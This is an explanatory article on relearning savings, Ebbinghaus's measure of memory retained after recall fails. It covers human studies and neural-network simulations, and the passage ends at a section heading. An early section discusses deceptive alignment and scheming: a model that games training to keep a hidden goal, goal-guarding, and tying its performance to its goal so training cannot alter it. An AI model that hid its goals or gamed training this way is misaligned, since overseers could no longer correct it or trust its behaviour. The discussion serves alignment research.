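# Relearning savings: faster relearning as a measure of knowledge retained after behavior has disappeared

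## What relearning savings measures, and why it matters for hidden goals

Relearning savings is how much less effort a learner needs to relearn something than it needed the first time, or than a learner that never knew it would need. Psychologists introduced the measure to detect memories that a person can no longer recall. Machine-learning researchers now use it to test whether an AI system still stores knowledge that has disappeared from its behavior. It may also be relevant to the harder problem of whether an AI system has a goal that its behavior does not reveal, and whether further training has changed that goal.

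In *Memory* (1885), the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus explained the idea with the example of someone who learns a poem by heart and then never repeats it. Half a year later, the person can recall only a few fragments, however hard they try, and would score close to zero on a recall test. Yet they can relearn the poem in noticeably less time, or with noticeably fewer repetitions, than they first needed. Relearning it also takes less work than learning a new poem of the same kind and length. Ebbinghaus concluded that the poem still existed in some form, and he used the difference in effort to measure what remained.

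The comparison with a new poem matters because a person who has spent the half year memorizing other verse will have become better at memorizing, and may beat the old time even if they retain nothing of the old poem. That practice would help with a new poem too, so if they still learn the old poem faster than an equally difficult new one, the earlier learning is the likely reason.

Ebbinghaus looked for another measure of memory because recall can only succeed or fail. Two people who both fail to recite a poem get the same mark on a recall test, even if one could relearn it in a single reading and the other would have to start from nothing. Measuring how long each takes to relearn the poem shows this difference.

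### The savings score

The score expresses the effort saved as a share of the original effort:

savings = (first effort − second effort) / first effort

In an example from Murre and Dros (2015), *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, a person needs 25 repetitions to learn a list and 20 to relearn it a day later. The saving is 5 repetitions out of 25, or 20 percent. A score of 0 means that relearning took as long as learning did, and 100 percent means that the person still knew the whole list. Scores can also be negative. If relearning took 30 repetitions, the score would be minus 20 percent, which might happen if something learned in between interfered.

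Ebbinghaus stated two conditions for savings measurements to be meaningful. There must be a recognizable point at which learning is complete, such as the first recitation without error. The learner must also need about the same number of repetitions each time under the same conditions, since otherwise a difference between two counts could be due to chance. Researchers later considered savings too unreliable compared with other tests of memory, partly because of the criterion chosen for complete learning. A single difficult syllable can delay a perfect recitation by several repetitions. As a remedy, Murre and Dros describe stopping at a lower threshold, such as 50 percent correct.

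What a particular size of score means is a separate matter. Murre and Chessa (2023), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, prove that under one assumption the score equals the fraction of the memory that has survived. The assumption is that every repetition adds the same amount of memory strength. Call that amount ν, the first effort L and the second effort Lₜ. First learning builds a strength of νL. After some time a fraction f is left, which is νLf, and relearning has to add νLₜ to get back to the original level:

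νL = νLf + νLₜ

Dividing by ν and rearranging gives (L − Lₜ)/L = f, where the left side is the savings score. The memory's initial strength drops out of the equation.

If repetitions don't all add the same amount of strength, the savings score no longer equals the fraction of memory retained. Suppose the first 10 of 25 repetitions build half of the memory's strength and the remaining 15 build the other half. A learner who has kept half of the original strength then needs 15 repetitions to relearn the material, so the score is 40 percent even though half of the memory survived. A higher score still indicates a stronger surviving memory, as long as more surviving strength always means fewer repetitions to relearn. This caution is relevant to neural networks because their training usually brings large gains early and small ones late. A score of 60 percent in a network is evidence of more retention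 than a score of 30 percent, but it is weak evidence of twice as much.

### From people to trained models

A language model is a mathematical function that predicts how a text continues. Its weights are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the function computes, and they store whatever the model has learned. Training changes the weights in gradient steps. Each step runs the model on a batch of examples, calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller or narrower set of data. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training.

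With these terms, the savings formula carries over almost unchanged. Effort is the number of gradient steps or training examples a model needs to reach a chosen accuracy. Researchers who study models have two advantages over psychologists. First, a person who relearns a poem no longer has the half-forgotten memory being measured, but a researcher can retrain a copy of a checkpoint and keep the original. Second, a researcher can train another model in nearly the same way but without the material in question. This never-taught control serves the same purpose as Ebbinghaus's new poem, but it is a better comparison because both models train on exactly the same material in the relearning test.

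Researchers can also look inside a model without retraining it. As a model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which make up the model's internal representation of the text. A probe is a simple classifier that extracts one piece of information from the activations, such as whether a sentence is about medicine. Representation similarity measures how alike two models or checkpoints arrange the same inputs internally. If both place "wolf" near "dog" and far from "invoice", they score as similar on those words, even if their individual activations differ.

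All of these methods distinguish suppressed knowledge, which is absent from a model's behavior but still present in its weights, from erased knowledge, which is absent from both. Fine-tuning a model to answer "I don't know" to every question about chemistry may change little besides its answers, and the model may recover its knowledge of chemistry after a few gradient steps. If the fine-tuning had removed that knowledge, the model should need about as much training to learn chemistry as a control model that was never taught it.

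The opening chapter of Ebbinghaus's book contains an early version of this distinction. He wrote that mental states that have left consciousness have not simply ceased to exist, and that we infer their survival from their effects, much as we infer that there are stars below the horizon. Sometimes a memory returns, either on demand or unbidden. But he also included cases in which the old experience never returns and only makes similar thinking easier. This last effect makes it harder to treat savings as proof of suppression. A model that once studied chemistry may relearn a particular reaction quickly because the reaction is still in its weights, or because it has kept a general skill with chemical formulas. Both are left over from the earlier training, but only the first means that the model retained the reaction itself. Knowledge can also be partly lost, so suppressed and erased are best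 treated as the ends of a range.

### Goals that behavior does not reveal

A goal could be hidden in much the same way as suppressed knowledge. A latent goal is an aim encoded in a model that the model's present behavior does not reveal. AI safety researchers worry that a model might have a reason to keep such a goal hidden. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a model that behaves as its developers intend only because this gets it through training with its own aims intact. Watching how it behaves during training cannot distinguish it from a model that shares the developers' aims, just as testing recall could not reveal what remained of the forgotten poem.

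*Scheming AIs*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), is the fullest treatment of what training would then do to the hidden aim. He says a model is training-gaming when it understands how its developers train it and deliberately aims for a high score, or reward. A schemer does this to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Carlsmith's rough personal estimate was about a 25 percent chance that a goal-directed model somewhat more capable than humans, built with the ordinary training methods of the time, would scheme.

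Why would a high score serve a hidden goal? The usual answer, which Carlsmith calls the classic goal-guarding story, has three steps:

1. The model has a goal that reaches beyond the period over which training scores it, so it stands to gain if later systems with the same goal survive and acquire power.
2. If the model aims for reward, the goals that come out of training will be ones it would want to see promoted. If it does not aim for reward, this will be less true.
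3. The surviving goals later gain enough power, with enough probability, to make the whole strategy worthwhile.

The second step is the goal-guarding hypothesis. It concerns how training affects goals that are not visible in behavior, so relearning savings might be relevant to it.

In the strict form of the hypothesis, which Carlsmith calls the crystallization hypothesis, a model's goals basically stop changing once it starts training-gaming. In the looser form, the goals may keep changing, but much less than they otherwise would, and not so much that training-gaming stops making sense for the model.

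The argument for the strict form assumes that a model has two separable parts, a "goal slot" that holds its goal and an engine of skills and reasoning that pursues that goal. Once the model aims for reward, even if only as a means to something else, the engine is already directed at the best target for training, and changing the goal could only direct it at a worse one. Gradient steps would therefore improve the engine and leave the goal unchanged.

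Carlsmith doubts that a model's goals can be separated so neatly from its capabilities. In a model with what he calls messy goal-directedness, the goals are tangled up with the habits, tastes, impulses and patterns of attention that also make the model capable. He imagines an altruist with no interest in bricks who agrees to stack them in the desert for a million years, in return for billions of dollars at the end to spend as he likes. While he works, a machine adjusts his brain, making whatever he just did more likely each time he stacks better than expected and less likely each time he stacks worse. On the crystallization view, his altruism is safe as long as he stacks as well as he can, because the adjustments would improve only his stacking. Carlsmith thinks it more plausible that the man would come to love good brickwork and feel revulsion at bad brickwork. The care that makes him a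 better stacker is already a kind of value, so the machine could hardly improve his stacking without strengthening that value too.

This reply is a much stronger objection to the strict form than to the looser one. Carlsmith's companion example is an animal rights activist who works at a factory farm for decades, under a similar machine, to donate the wages. The activist may well grow callous toward the animals nearby and still give the money away at the end. A hidden goal could likewise shift a little and stay close enough to the original for the strategy to work. A model that wants paperclips would still gain something by empowering a successor that wants blue paperclips, even though the successor has to spend resources on paint. Carlsmith is unsure how much the goals would change. His intuition is that if training pushes hard for maximal reward and the goals keep changing at all, they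 will probably change a lot, and that gentler training might leave them roughly the same. Thought experiments like these can't settle that question, and he looks to empirical work for more evidence.

A different objection, which Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, holds even if the goal slot is perfectly separate. Very many goals would give a model the same reason to aim for reward. A model that wants to escape and make paperclips will try to do well in training, and so will a model that wants to escape and make staples. Once training-gaming has begun, the content of the goal doesn't affect the score, so optimizing the score does nothing to preserve that content. The goal can then "float around" among all the goals that would motivate the same conduct. Other training pressures could also push it along, such as regularization, a common technique that favors some settings of the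 weights regardless of the task. A paperclip goal could turn into a staple goal without any change in the model's behavior.

The objection becomes circular if the model can foresee this. A paperclip-seeking model that expects to become a staple-seeking one gains little from a high score and may stop trying for it. But if the staple-seeking model would stop trying for the same reason, it would score poorly and training would not produce it, so the paperclip-seeking model would again have a reason to try. Carlsmith does not resolve this circularity. He guesses that a model which knew its goal would be replaced in this way would not game training at all, unless models with different goals could somehow cooperate. He also considers models that might tie their performance to their goal, for instance by checking that the goal is still paperclips and performing badly if it is not. Changing the goal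 would then lower the score, so training would tend to leave it in place. He thinks this would be hard to arrange for any model that is not wildly superhuman, partly because training could remove the check.

Grace's objection leaves two possibilities for a latent goal that persists through further training. The goal may be frozen, meaning its content has stayed the same, or drifted, meaning its content has changed while the model's behavior has not. Researchers who identify a hidden goal at an early checkpoint still know the later model's goal if it is frozen. If it has drifted, their knowledge is out of date, and they can't tell this from the model's continued good behavior.

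Whether relearning savings can distinguish a frozen goal from a drifted one is an open question, because nobody designed the measure for goals. Ebbinghaus devised it for material that a person can recite, and later psychologists extended it to skills. Murre and Chessa cite a 1958 study that used it for perceptual-motor skills. It is obvious when someone has relearned a fact or a skill, but for a goal, researchers would have to decide what behavior counts as relearning. Good conduct in training can't count, because by Grace's argument the paperclip model and the staple model both show it. The test would need situations in which the two models act differently. Even then, a model that once pursued paperclips might quickly learn to pursue staples, because both goals involve much the same planning.

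Ebbinghaus wrote that no one could know in advance whether savings was the right measure even of memory, just as chemists could not know beforehand whether heat or electricity gives the true measure of chemical affinity. One had to adopt the measure and see whether it produced consistent results and correct predictions. The natural place to test savings as a measure of hidden goals is a model in which researchers have planted such a goal themselves, so that they know the right answer before they measure.

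## Memory experiments on people

Ebbinghaus was the only subject of his own experiments. He first tried memorizing tones, digits and stanzas of Byron's *Don Juan*. Tones were cumbersome, the ten digits did not suit the long experiments he planned, and the verses evoked meanings that varied too much. He settled on nonsense syllables, which have few associations that could make one list easier than another. Murre and Dros, who repeated his forgetting experiment in Dutch, used syllables such as "wes", "hom" and "niem".

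Ebbinghaus arranged his syllables in rows of 13, with eight rows to a list. He read each row softly at 150 syllables a minute, always from first to last, until he could recite it twice in succession without a mistake. After a delay of about 20 minutes to 31 days, he relearned the list and compared the relearning time with the original learning time. He used 12 to 45 lists for each delay, and the work took seven months, with up to three sessions a day. Because he learned more slowly later in the day, he subtracted 5 percent from his noon times and 13 percent from his evening times.

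Murre and Dros kept Ebbinghaus's delays and most of his procedure. Their only subject was Joeri Dros, then 22, who spent about 70 hours over 75 days learning and relearning 69 lists. He counted a list as learned after one correct recitation instead of two, because Ebbinghaus later found no essential difference between the two criteria. He first practiced on 33 other lists so that he would not still be improving at the task during the experiment.

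The table gives the percentage of the original effort that each man saved. Ebbinghaus measured effort as time, while Dros recorded both repetitions and time.

| Delay | Ebbinghaus, time | Dros, repetitions | Dros, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58.2 | 47.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 hour | 44.2 | 37.3 | 33.5 |
| 9 hours | 35.8 | 27.6 | 27.1 |
| 1 day | 33.7 | 31.7 | 31.5 |
| 2 days | 27.8 | 23.0 | 23.9 |
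| 6 days | 25.4 | 16.8 | 18.4 |
| 31 days | 21.1 | 4.1 | 9.0 |

Both men lost more in the first hour than in the following month. The curves are very similar for experiments done 130 years apart and in different languages, except at 31 days. Dros's result at that interval is the exception, since two subjects in an earlier German replication, Mack and Seitz, still saved 26 and 20 percent after 31 days.

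Part of the reason may be that Dros became slower at learning as the experiment went on. The time he needed to learn a new list rose by an average of 2.67 seconds a day, perhaps because of fatigue or interference from earlier lists. He had learned the lists for the 31-day delay near the beginning, when he was fastest, and relearned them a month later, when he was slower. Correcting for this raises his savings at 31 days to 13.7 percent, which is still low. His slowdown made the measured savings understate what he remembered, the opposite of the practice effect that a comparison with a new poem controls for.

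### The jump at 24 hours

Dros's savings were higher after one day than after nine hours. Mack's also rose, from 28.5 percent at nine hours to 31.6 percent at one day and 36.5 percent at two days. Ebbinghaus's savings fell less over the first night than the earlier trend would suggest. He attributed this to measurement error, but he got a very similar score when he later repeated the one-day test.

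To test whether the jump is real, Murre and Dros fitted a smooth forgetting curve to each person's data, with and without a constant boost from one day onward. The best-fitting boost was 3 percentage points for Ebbinghaus and 13 for Mack. For Dros it was only 1 point, which they count as no evidence of a jump, though his very low score at 31 days probably affected the fit. On average the boost improved the fit slightly, but by less than the usual threshold for a meaningful difference. Murre and Dros still think a jump most probable, partly because later research showed that sleep helps memory, but none of these savings experiments varied sleep. The jump is plausible, and although the evidence for it is rather weak, it is a reason not to assume that savings fall steadily with time.

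### How strongly the material was first learned

Murre and Chessa argue that savings has an advantage over recall when a person has learned one list thoroughly and another only just well enough to recite it once. Initial strength drops out of their equation, so the savings curve has the same shape however strongly the person first learned the material. If savings depended heavily on initial strength, it would be hard to tell whether someone who retained more had forgotten more slowly or had learned the material better at first.

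The drop in recall depends on how strong a memory was at the start, even when the proportion lost is the same. Suppose one list starts with a 100 percent chance of recall per item and another with 25 percent, and both memories lose half their strength in a day. Recall falls by 50 percentage points for the first list and by 12.5 for the second, so the stronger memory seems to fade four times as fast, although the savings score is 50 percent for both.

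The proof assumes that every repetition strengthens a memory by the same amount, and that the fraction of a memory lost depends only on the time elapsed. It therefore can't establish whether strong and weak memories fade at the same rate. If thorough learning makes a memory last longer, savings will be higher for thoroughly learned material.

Murre and Chessa check the assumption of equal gains against another of Ebbinghaus's experiments. He read lists a fixed number of times on one day, from 8 to 64, and on the next day measured how long he needed to learn them completely. If every repetition adds the same strength, and a fraction Q of it survives the night, the second day's effort should be

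L₂ = L − Q × L₁

where L₁ is the time spent on the first day and L is the time needed to learn a list from nothing. Other measurements by Ebbinghaus supply all the numbers. L was 1,270 seconds, Q was 0.337 and one reading of a list took about 40 seconds. For a list read 8 times the day before, the formula predicts 1,162 seconds, and Ebbinghaus needed 1,167. For 64 readings it predicts 403, and he needed 454. Across all the conditions the formula explains 99.75 percent of the variance, without any number adjusted to improve the fit.

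The fit does not establish that learning was linear, so it does not settle an objection that the psychologist John Wixted raised in 1990. He argued that fitting a forgetting curve to savings data is meaningless if learning is nonlinear in some unknown way. Suppose strength grows with the square root of effort, so that four times the effort gives twice the strength. A memory that has lost half its strength is then as strong as a quarter of the original effort would have made it. Relearning takes the other three quarters, so the savings score is 25 percent even though half of the memory survived. This is true for any amount of first-day effort, so a graph of first-day against second-day effort is again a straight line, and the formula above still holds with Q equal to 0.25.

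Ebbinghaus's straight line therefore fits at least two accounts of learning. In both, the savings score doesn't depend on how strongly he first learned the list, so the data support Murre and Chessa's main claim for his material. But they don't establish that a score of 34 percent means 34 percent of the memory was left. Wixted's objection still applies to the size of the score and to any attempt to infer the exact course of forgetting from a series of scores.

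Savings also fails as a measure when the material is too easy, because the first learning has to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. Murre and Dros imagine people who can learn a row in a single attempt but always forget it within ten minutes. A day later, they would recall nothing, yet they would again need just one attempt, so their savings would be 100 percent.

### Pairs that people can neither recall nor recognize

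So far the comparison has been with recall, where people must produce the answer themselves. Recognition is usually easier, since they only have to pick out the right answer. Ebbinghaus regarded both as introspective methods. As Roediger (1990) explains, he thought they could accurately measure only the memories that a person can call up at will, and he devised savings to measure the others. But several later psychologists found recognition to be more sensitive than savings. If they were right, savings would detect little that recognition misses.

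Relearning was difficult to compare fairly with an ordinary memory test, because relearning is measured in repetitions and the test in correct answers. In 1971 the psychologist Thomas Nelson devised a method that avoided this problem. His subjects learned pairs of numbers and nouns, such as 17–DOCTOR, and returned later for a memory test. He left some of the pairs they had failed unchanged and shuffled the numbers and nouns in the rest to make new pairs, so that 44–BOOK and 96–CHAIR might become 96–BOOK and 44–CHAIR. The subjects then studied the old and new pairs together, and savings was the difference in how well they learned the two kinds.

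Like Ebbinghaus's new poem, the new pairs control for skill at memorizing. They also control for familiarity with the individual numbers and nouns, because the subject has met them all before. The new pairs differ only in which number goes with which noun. The remaining bias probably works against finding savings, because the old pairs are ones the person has already failed to retain and may be harder than average.

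In 1978 Nelson used this method to demonstrate savings for pairs that people had neither recalled nor recognized. Groninger and Groninger (1980), in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, pointed out a possible flaw. People remember better when the test resembles the one they prepared for. Nelson's subjects had learned the pairs through recall tests, and he measured savings with a recall test too, so recognition was at a disadvantage. Groninger and Groninger instead had 35 students learn 20 pairs through recognition tests and return two, three or four weeks later.

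The students first tried to recall the noun for each number, and failed on more than 80 percent of them. They then received a sheet with all 20 numbers and all 20 nouns and tried to match them. The sheet never presented a correct pair, so this test could not refresh their memory of one. After a single study trial with the old and new pairs, they took three more tests. The percentages of correct answers were:

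| Pairs not recalled before relearning | Test after relearning | Old pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not recognized | Recall within 8 seconds | 38.3 | 25.3 |
| Not recognized | Recall without time limit | 38.3 | 31.3 |
| Not recognized | Recognition | 46.0 | 33.7 |
| Recognized | Recall within 8 seconds | 60.0 | 27.3 |
| Recognized | Recall without time limit | 65.0 | 40.9 |
| Recognized | Recognition | 62.5 | 43.2 |

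Among pairs that the students had not recognized, old pairs had an advantage of 7 to 13 percentage points over new ones. The smallest difference was only borderline significant, but a separate student-by-student analysis showed savings on all three tests. Among pairs that the students had recognized, the advantage was larger, at 19 to 33 points, as one would expect if those memories were stronger. However, this group included only 40 old and 44 new pairs.

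The amount left in the "unrecognized" memories depends somewhat on the recognition test. The students had chosen among five nouns during learning, but on their return they had to match 20 numbers with 20 nouns. They might have recognized some of the failed pairs in an easier test. Still, the experiment, whose design favored recognition, is good evidence that people can fail a demanding recognition test without having lost the memory.

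Groninger and Groninger considered two explanations for faster relearning. A memory may survive in a form too weak to use, and the extra study trial may strengthen it enough for recall. Or the trial may restore a way of retrieving the answer. For example, a student who learned 49–MONEY by thinking of the gold rush of 1849 might no longer think of it when shown the number weeks later. Seeing the pair again could remind the student of the gold rush, making the pair easier to remember. Under either explanation, something from the first learning has survived, but it need not be a weak memory of the exact answer.

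### Pictures, translations and the choice of test

Colin MacLeod extended the method to other materials in a series of experiments from 1988, which he recounts in *The Six R's of Remembering*. He found savings for words, line drawings and photographs, even when he used a recognition test to decide which items people had forgotten, as in Nelson's study.

MacLeod found savings when the test after relearning was recall, but not when it was recognition. Because recognition requires less retrieval than recall, he suggested at the time that relearning may make memories easier to retrieve as well as storing them better. Groninger and Groninger, however, did find an advantage on a recognition test after relearning. Finding no savings with one test does not by itself show that nothing is left.

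In an earlier experiment, from his 1976 dissertation, MacLeod had people learn numbers paired with English or French words, such as 27–*maison* and 56–horse. Weeks later he had them relearn the pairs they had forgotten, some unchanged and others with the word translated, so that 27–*maison* became 27–house. They relearned the translated pairs as well as the unchanged ones, with entirely new pairs as the baseline for both. The memory that helped them was apparently of the word's meaning, not of the word in a particular language.

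The translated pairs show that faster relearning of 27–*maison* than of a new pair is not enough to conclude that people retained the French word. A savings experiment can identify what people retained only to the extent that the comparison items differ from the old ones in that respect alone.

### Practice over decades

Nelson's method controls for practice by giving the same person old and new pairs at the same time, but it does not measure the size of the practice effect. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) describes a case that gives some idea of that size. In 1998 and 1999 the psychologist Denis Cousineau spent 74 one-hour sessions searching displays for unfamiliar shapes, which were circles with four spokes. Twenty-two years later he did 15 more sessions with the same shapes, then 15 with a new set of similar ones.

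With the old shapes, he was about as fast at the start as he had been in the 12th session of his original training. The extra time he needed for each additional shape in the display, a better measure of the search itself, was close to its final level from 1999. With the new shapes, he had to learn to search again, but he did better than he had as a beginner. Comparing him only with his younger self would therefore have counted some general skill as memory for the old shapes. How much this general skill helped is uncertain, because he did the new shapes last, after 15 sessions of fresh practice. The old shapes looked familiar to him, and he had occasionally seen them while preparing publications, so this was not a case of savings without recognition.

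For his dissertation in 1954, Richard Atkinson memorized sequences of adjectives so that he could score his subjects' answers as they gave them. Sixty-seven years later, he learned two new lists of these adjectives, with half of each list in the original order and half scrambled. As each word appeared, he tried to name the next one. Over 15 rounds, he averaged 2.9 correct words in the original order and 1.6 in the scrambled order. He reported that he did not realize during the test that any of the words came from his dissertation.

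Atkinson must have met adjectives such as "angry" and "timid" many times since 1954, so they can't test whether he remembered the individual words. But he is unlikely to have met them often in the same sequence, and scrambling them isolates his memory for that sequence. The evidence is slight, since it comes from one subject and two lists. Maxcey and colleagues gave no significance test because so small a sample could have produced the difference by chance, and they call the result suggestive.

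### Adoptees and a lost first language

Children adopted from abroad often stop hearing their first language abruptly. Most catch up with their peers in the new language within a few years, and as adults they have no conscious memory of the old one. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research on such adoptees as background to its own work with speech-recognition models that imitate adoption. Korean-born adoptees who grew up in Sweden and the Netherlands relearned Korean sound contrasts unusually fast. They had heard Korean in everyday life as children, and much of a lifetime had passed before they relearned the contrasts.

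Among the adoptees in Sweden, the advantage held only for sounds. They scored below Swedish speakers who had not been adopted when judging whether Korean sentences were grammatical. An overall Korean score could have hidden this difference, or even made it look as if they had retained nothing.

Plantinga and colleagues also cite brain imaging studies of adoptees who first heard Mandarin but grew up speaking French. The adoptees' brain activity was closer to that of people who had kept up their Mandarin than to that of people who spoke only French. This is evidence that early exposure had a lasting effect on the brain, but it doesn't indicate how much of the language the adoptees could relearn, or how quickly.

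Adoptees are an unusual test of savings because their own first learning can't serve as the baseline. Nobody counted how many times they heard each Korean sound as small children, and adults learn differently from children. Researchers instead compare them with people who grew up with the same new language and never learned the old one. This comparison is less secure than the one with Nelson's shuffled pairs, because adoptees may differ from other learners in more than their early exposure. For example, they might be more interested in Korean. Their poor results in grammar count against this explanation, since greater interest should have helped there too. Relearning can reveal a memory that recall and recognition tests both miss, but showing that the memory is of the lost material itself requires a comparison matched for practice and familiarity.

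## Simulations and proofs with small neural networks

Artificial neural networks make matched comparisons much easier. Researchers can pair inputs and outputs at random, so that no item gives a clue to any other, and they know exactly how the memory was damaged. They began studying relearning this way in the mid-1980s, with networks of no more than a few thousand weights. These networks are far simpler than a language model, but they help explain why relearning can restore lost knowledge and when it should fail.

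A network of this kind consists of units joined by weighted connections. The input is a pattern of numbers across the first group of units. Every later unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on its connections, adds them up and passes on a result. Most networks also have hidden units between the input and the output. Training adjusts the weights until each input produces the right output. Because all the items use the same connections, each weight can help store many items.

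This sharing makes a held-out relearning test possible, in which researchers retrain a network on some of the lost items and then test it on other lost items. If performance on the other items improves too, and the retraining items contain no clues to them, the improvement probably comes from something the network had kept.

### Old items that return without retraining

Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski first described this effect in *Learning and relearning in Boltzmann machines* (1986), using a toy model of reading. A modern re-implementation, *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading*, uses a network with 30 input, 20 hidden and 30 output units. The network learns 20 random pairings of a three-letter word with a meaning, and then the program sets a random half of its weights to zero. Retraining on 18 of the pairings partly restores the other two. Two held-out pairings are a very small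 sample, and the original experiment may have damaged the network differently.

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) ran a larger test and analyzed why the effect occurs. They trained a network with 10 input, 100 hidden and 10 output units to associate 100 pairs of random 10-bit patterns. After 1,300 passes through the set, it had learned them perfectly. They then trained it on five new pairs for 400 passes, without rehearsing the old ones, and its performance on the old pairs got worse. Finally, they retrained it on 50 of the old pairs and measured its error on both those 50 and the other 50.

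In the early passes of retraining, the pairs Hinton and Plaut left out improved nearly as much as the pairs they retrained, even when they retrained only 10 pairs and left out 90. Their explanation is that the network had spread its knowledge of each pair over many connections. Learning the five new pairs had moved the weights away from their old values, and retraining on any of the old pairs pushed all the weights back toward those values.

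Hinton and Plaut wanted to recover old memories without losing new ones. They gave every connection two weights and had the network add them together. The slow weight holds long-term knowledge, while the fast weight learns quickly but shrinks by 1 percent after every update. During retraining, the fast weights cancel the changes that the new pairs made to the slow weights, so the old pairs return. As the fast weights fade, the new pairs come back. Hinton and Plaut compare the retraining to correcting photographs from a camera that has gone out of focus. Comparing a sharp and a blurred picture of the same scene gives a correction that also works on blurred pictures of other scenes.

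Hinton and Plaut note that their analysis of the recovery applies just as well to a network with one ordinary weight per connection.

### A network with two weights

The smallest network that can show the effect has two input units, one output unit and no hidden units. If the inputs are x₁ and x₂ and the weights are w₁ and w₂, its output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The two weights define a point on a plane. For each item, the points that give the correct output form a straight line. The network has learned two items when its weights are at the point where their lines cross.

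Suppose item A has the input (1, 0), item B has the input (0.6, 0.8), and the correct output for both is 0. The solution is then (0, 0). Damage moves the weights to one of four points, (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with equal probability. Relearning A sets w₁ back to 0. It leaves w₂ alone, because A's second input is 0 and w₂ has no effect on A's output. B's output is 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂, so its squared error changes as follows:

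| Weights after damage | B's error before relearning A | Weights after relearning A | B's error after relearning A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.96 | (0, 1) | 0.64 |
| (−1, −1) | 1.96 | (0, −1) | 0.64 |
| (1, −1) | 0.04 | (0, −1) | 0.64 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.04 | (0, 1) | 0.64 |
| Average | 1.00 | | 0.64 |

B improves on average without being retrained, but it improves in only two of the four cases and gets worse in the other two. At (1, 1), the damage to both weights pushes B's output in the same direction, so repairing one weight helps. At (1, −1), the two errors nearly cancel (0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2), and relearning A removes one of them, so the other is no longer offset. A researcher who tested a single network from the bottom half of the table would see B get worse, even though relearning had restored one of the two weights to its original value.

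The size of the average gain depends on how much the two items overlap. B uses w₁ with a strength of 0.6, so relearning A removes 0.6² = 0.36 of B's average error. If B's input were (0, 1), it would not use w₁, and its error would be 1 both before and after relearning A in all four cases. A held-out test can therefore miss a partly retained memory if the retrained items don't share weights with it.

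The geometry shows that recovery doesn't depend on how close the damaged weights are to the old solution, although Hinton and Plaut at first thought it did. Doubling the damage in the example would make every error four times as large, but B would still lose 36 percent of its error on average. This average recovery depends on damage being equally likely in every direction. If damage always moved the weights to (1, −1), relearning A would increase B's error every time.

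In a network with many items, these small gains add up. Hinton and Plaut calculated how much the first small step of retraining on one item improves a second item, as a share of the gain from retraining on the second item directly. For random inputs of ones and zeros in a network without hidden units, the expected share is a quarter. If researchers retrain 50 of 100 items, each item left out gains a quarter of a unit from each of the 50, or 12.5 units. Each retrained item gains 1 unit from its own retraining and a quarter from each of the other 49, or 13.25 units. The ratio is 0.94, so at first both groups should improve at almost the same rate, as they did in the simulation. By the same formula, retraining only 10 items gives a ratio of 0.77.

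Two random patterns of ones and zeros usually share many active inputs. If the inputs can also be −1, positive and negative overlaps tend to cancel, and the transfer between any two items shrinks as the number of input units grows. But a larger network can hold more items. If it learns proportionally more items and researchers retrain the same fraction of them, the total gain for a left-out item stays about the same relative to the gain for a retrained one.

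The transfer also weakens as retraining continues. Retraining on A repairs the damage that affects A, so more and more of the remaining damage is the kind this retraining can't repair. A researcher who measures the held-out items only in the first few steps may therefore overestimate how much they will eventually recover.

Hinton and Plaut note that with enough training, networks tend to use different hidden units for unrelated items, so the items share fewer weights, which would reduce the transfer. In *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, a network that had learned to map written words to their meanings relearned to very different degrees depending on where it was damaged. The benefit to words left out of the retraining also varied considerably.

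### Savings after apparently catastrophic forgetting

In *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) measured savings instead of held-out recovery. French and Chater (2002), in *Using Noise to Compute Error Surfaces in Connectionist Networks*, credit them with the first use of Ebbinghaus's measure on neural networks. Hetherington and Seidenberg were responding to the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who had found that a network could lose most of what it had learned when trained on new material. People rarely forget so completely, so McCloskey and Cohen questioned whether such networks were realistic models of human learning.

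Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated their simulation of a network learning to add. They trained it for 40 epochs (passes through the whole set) on 16 sums that included a 1, such as 1 + 4, and then for 40 epochs on 16 sums that included a 2. Averaged over several runs, the number of correct answers to the first 16 sums fell from 16 to 8.6 after one epoch on the second set, and to 2.8 after five.

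The network was retrained on the 1s together with a new set, the 3s, to find out whether it had really lost the 1s. It got 12.5 percent of the 1s right before retraining, 86.3 percent after three epochs, and 97.5 percent after five.

The evidence for savings on the 1s is good, but the effect is much smaller than the jump from 12.5 to 97.5 percent. Over the first five epochs, the network did about equally well on the new 3s, so much of the rapid rise must come from something that helped with both sets, perhaps a general skill at addition. Over the first 25 epochs, however, it made significantly fewer errors on the 1s than on the 3s. Harder 3s do not explain this difference, because a control network that trained on both sets from the start learned them equally well.

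Hetherington and Seidenberg concluded that training on the 2s had not completely erased the 1s, and that a little practice should be enough to preserve them. They then trained a network in stages, adding new sums while phasing out old ones. It still got 91 percent of the 1s right 35 epochs after it had last trained on them. The catastrophic forgetting had depended largely on teaching the sums in separate blocks.

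French and Chater later used savings to compare ordinary training with a method that used random inputs to estimate which weight changes would damage old knowledge, and discouraged those changes. Each network learned the voting records and party membership of 20 members of the US Congress, one member at a time. French and Chater then saved the weights and counted how many epochs the network needed to relearn a single member. They restored the saved weights before testing the next member, so that relearning one could not help with another.

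The networks with ordinary training needed 30.8 epochs on average to relearn a member, and the protected networks needed 16.9. This difference was much clearer than the one in their average errors before relearning, which was only 0.05 on a scale where an error below 0.2 counted as learned. However, the two methods also differed in how many members needed no relearning, so part of the gap in relearning time reflects knowledge that a direct test would also have found.

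### Unrelated training can help too

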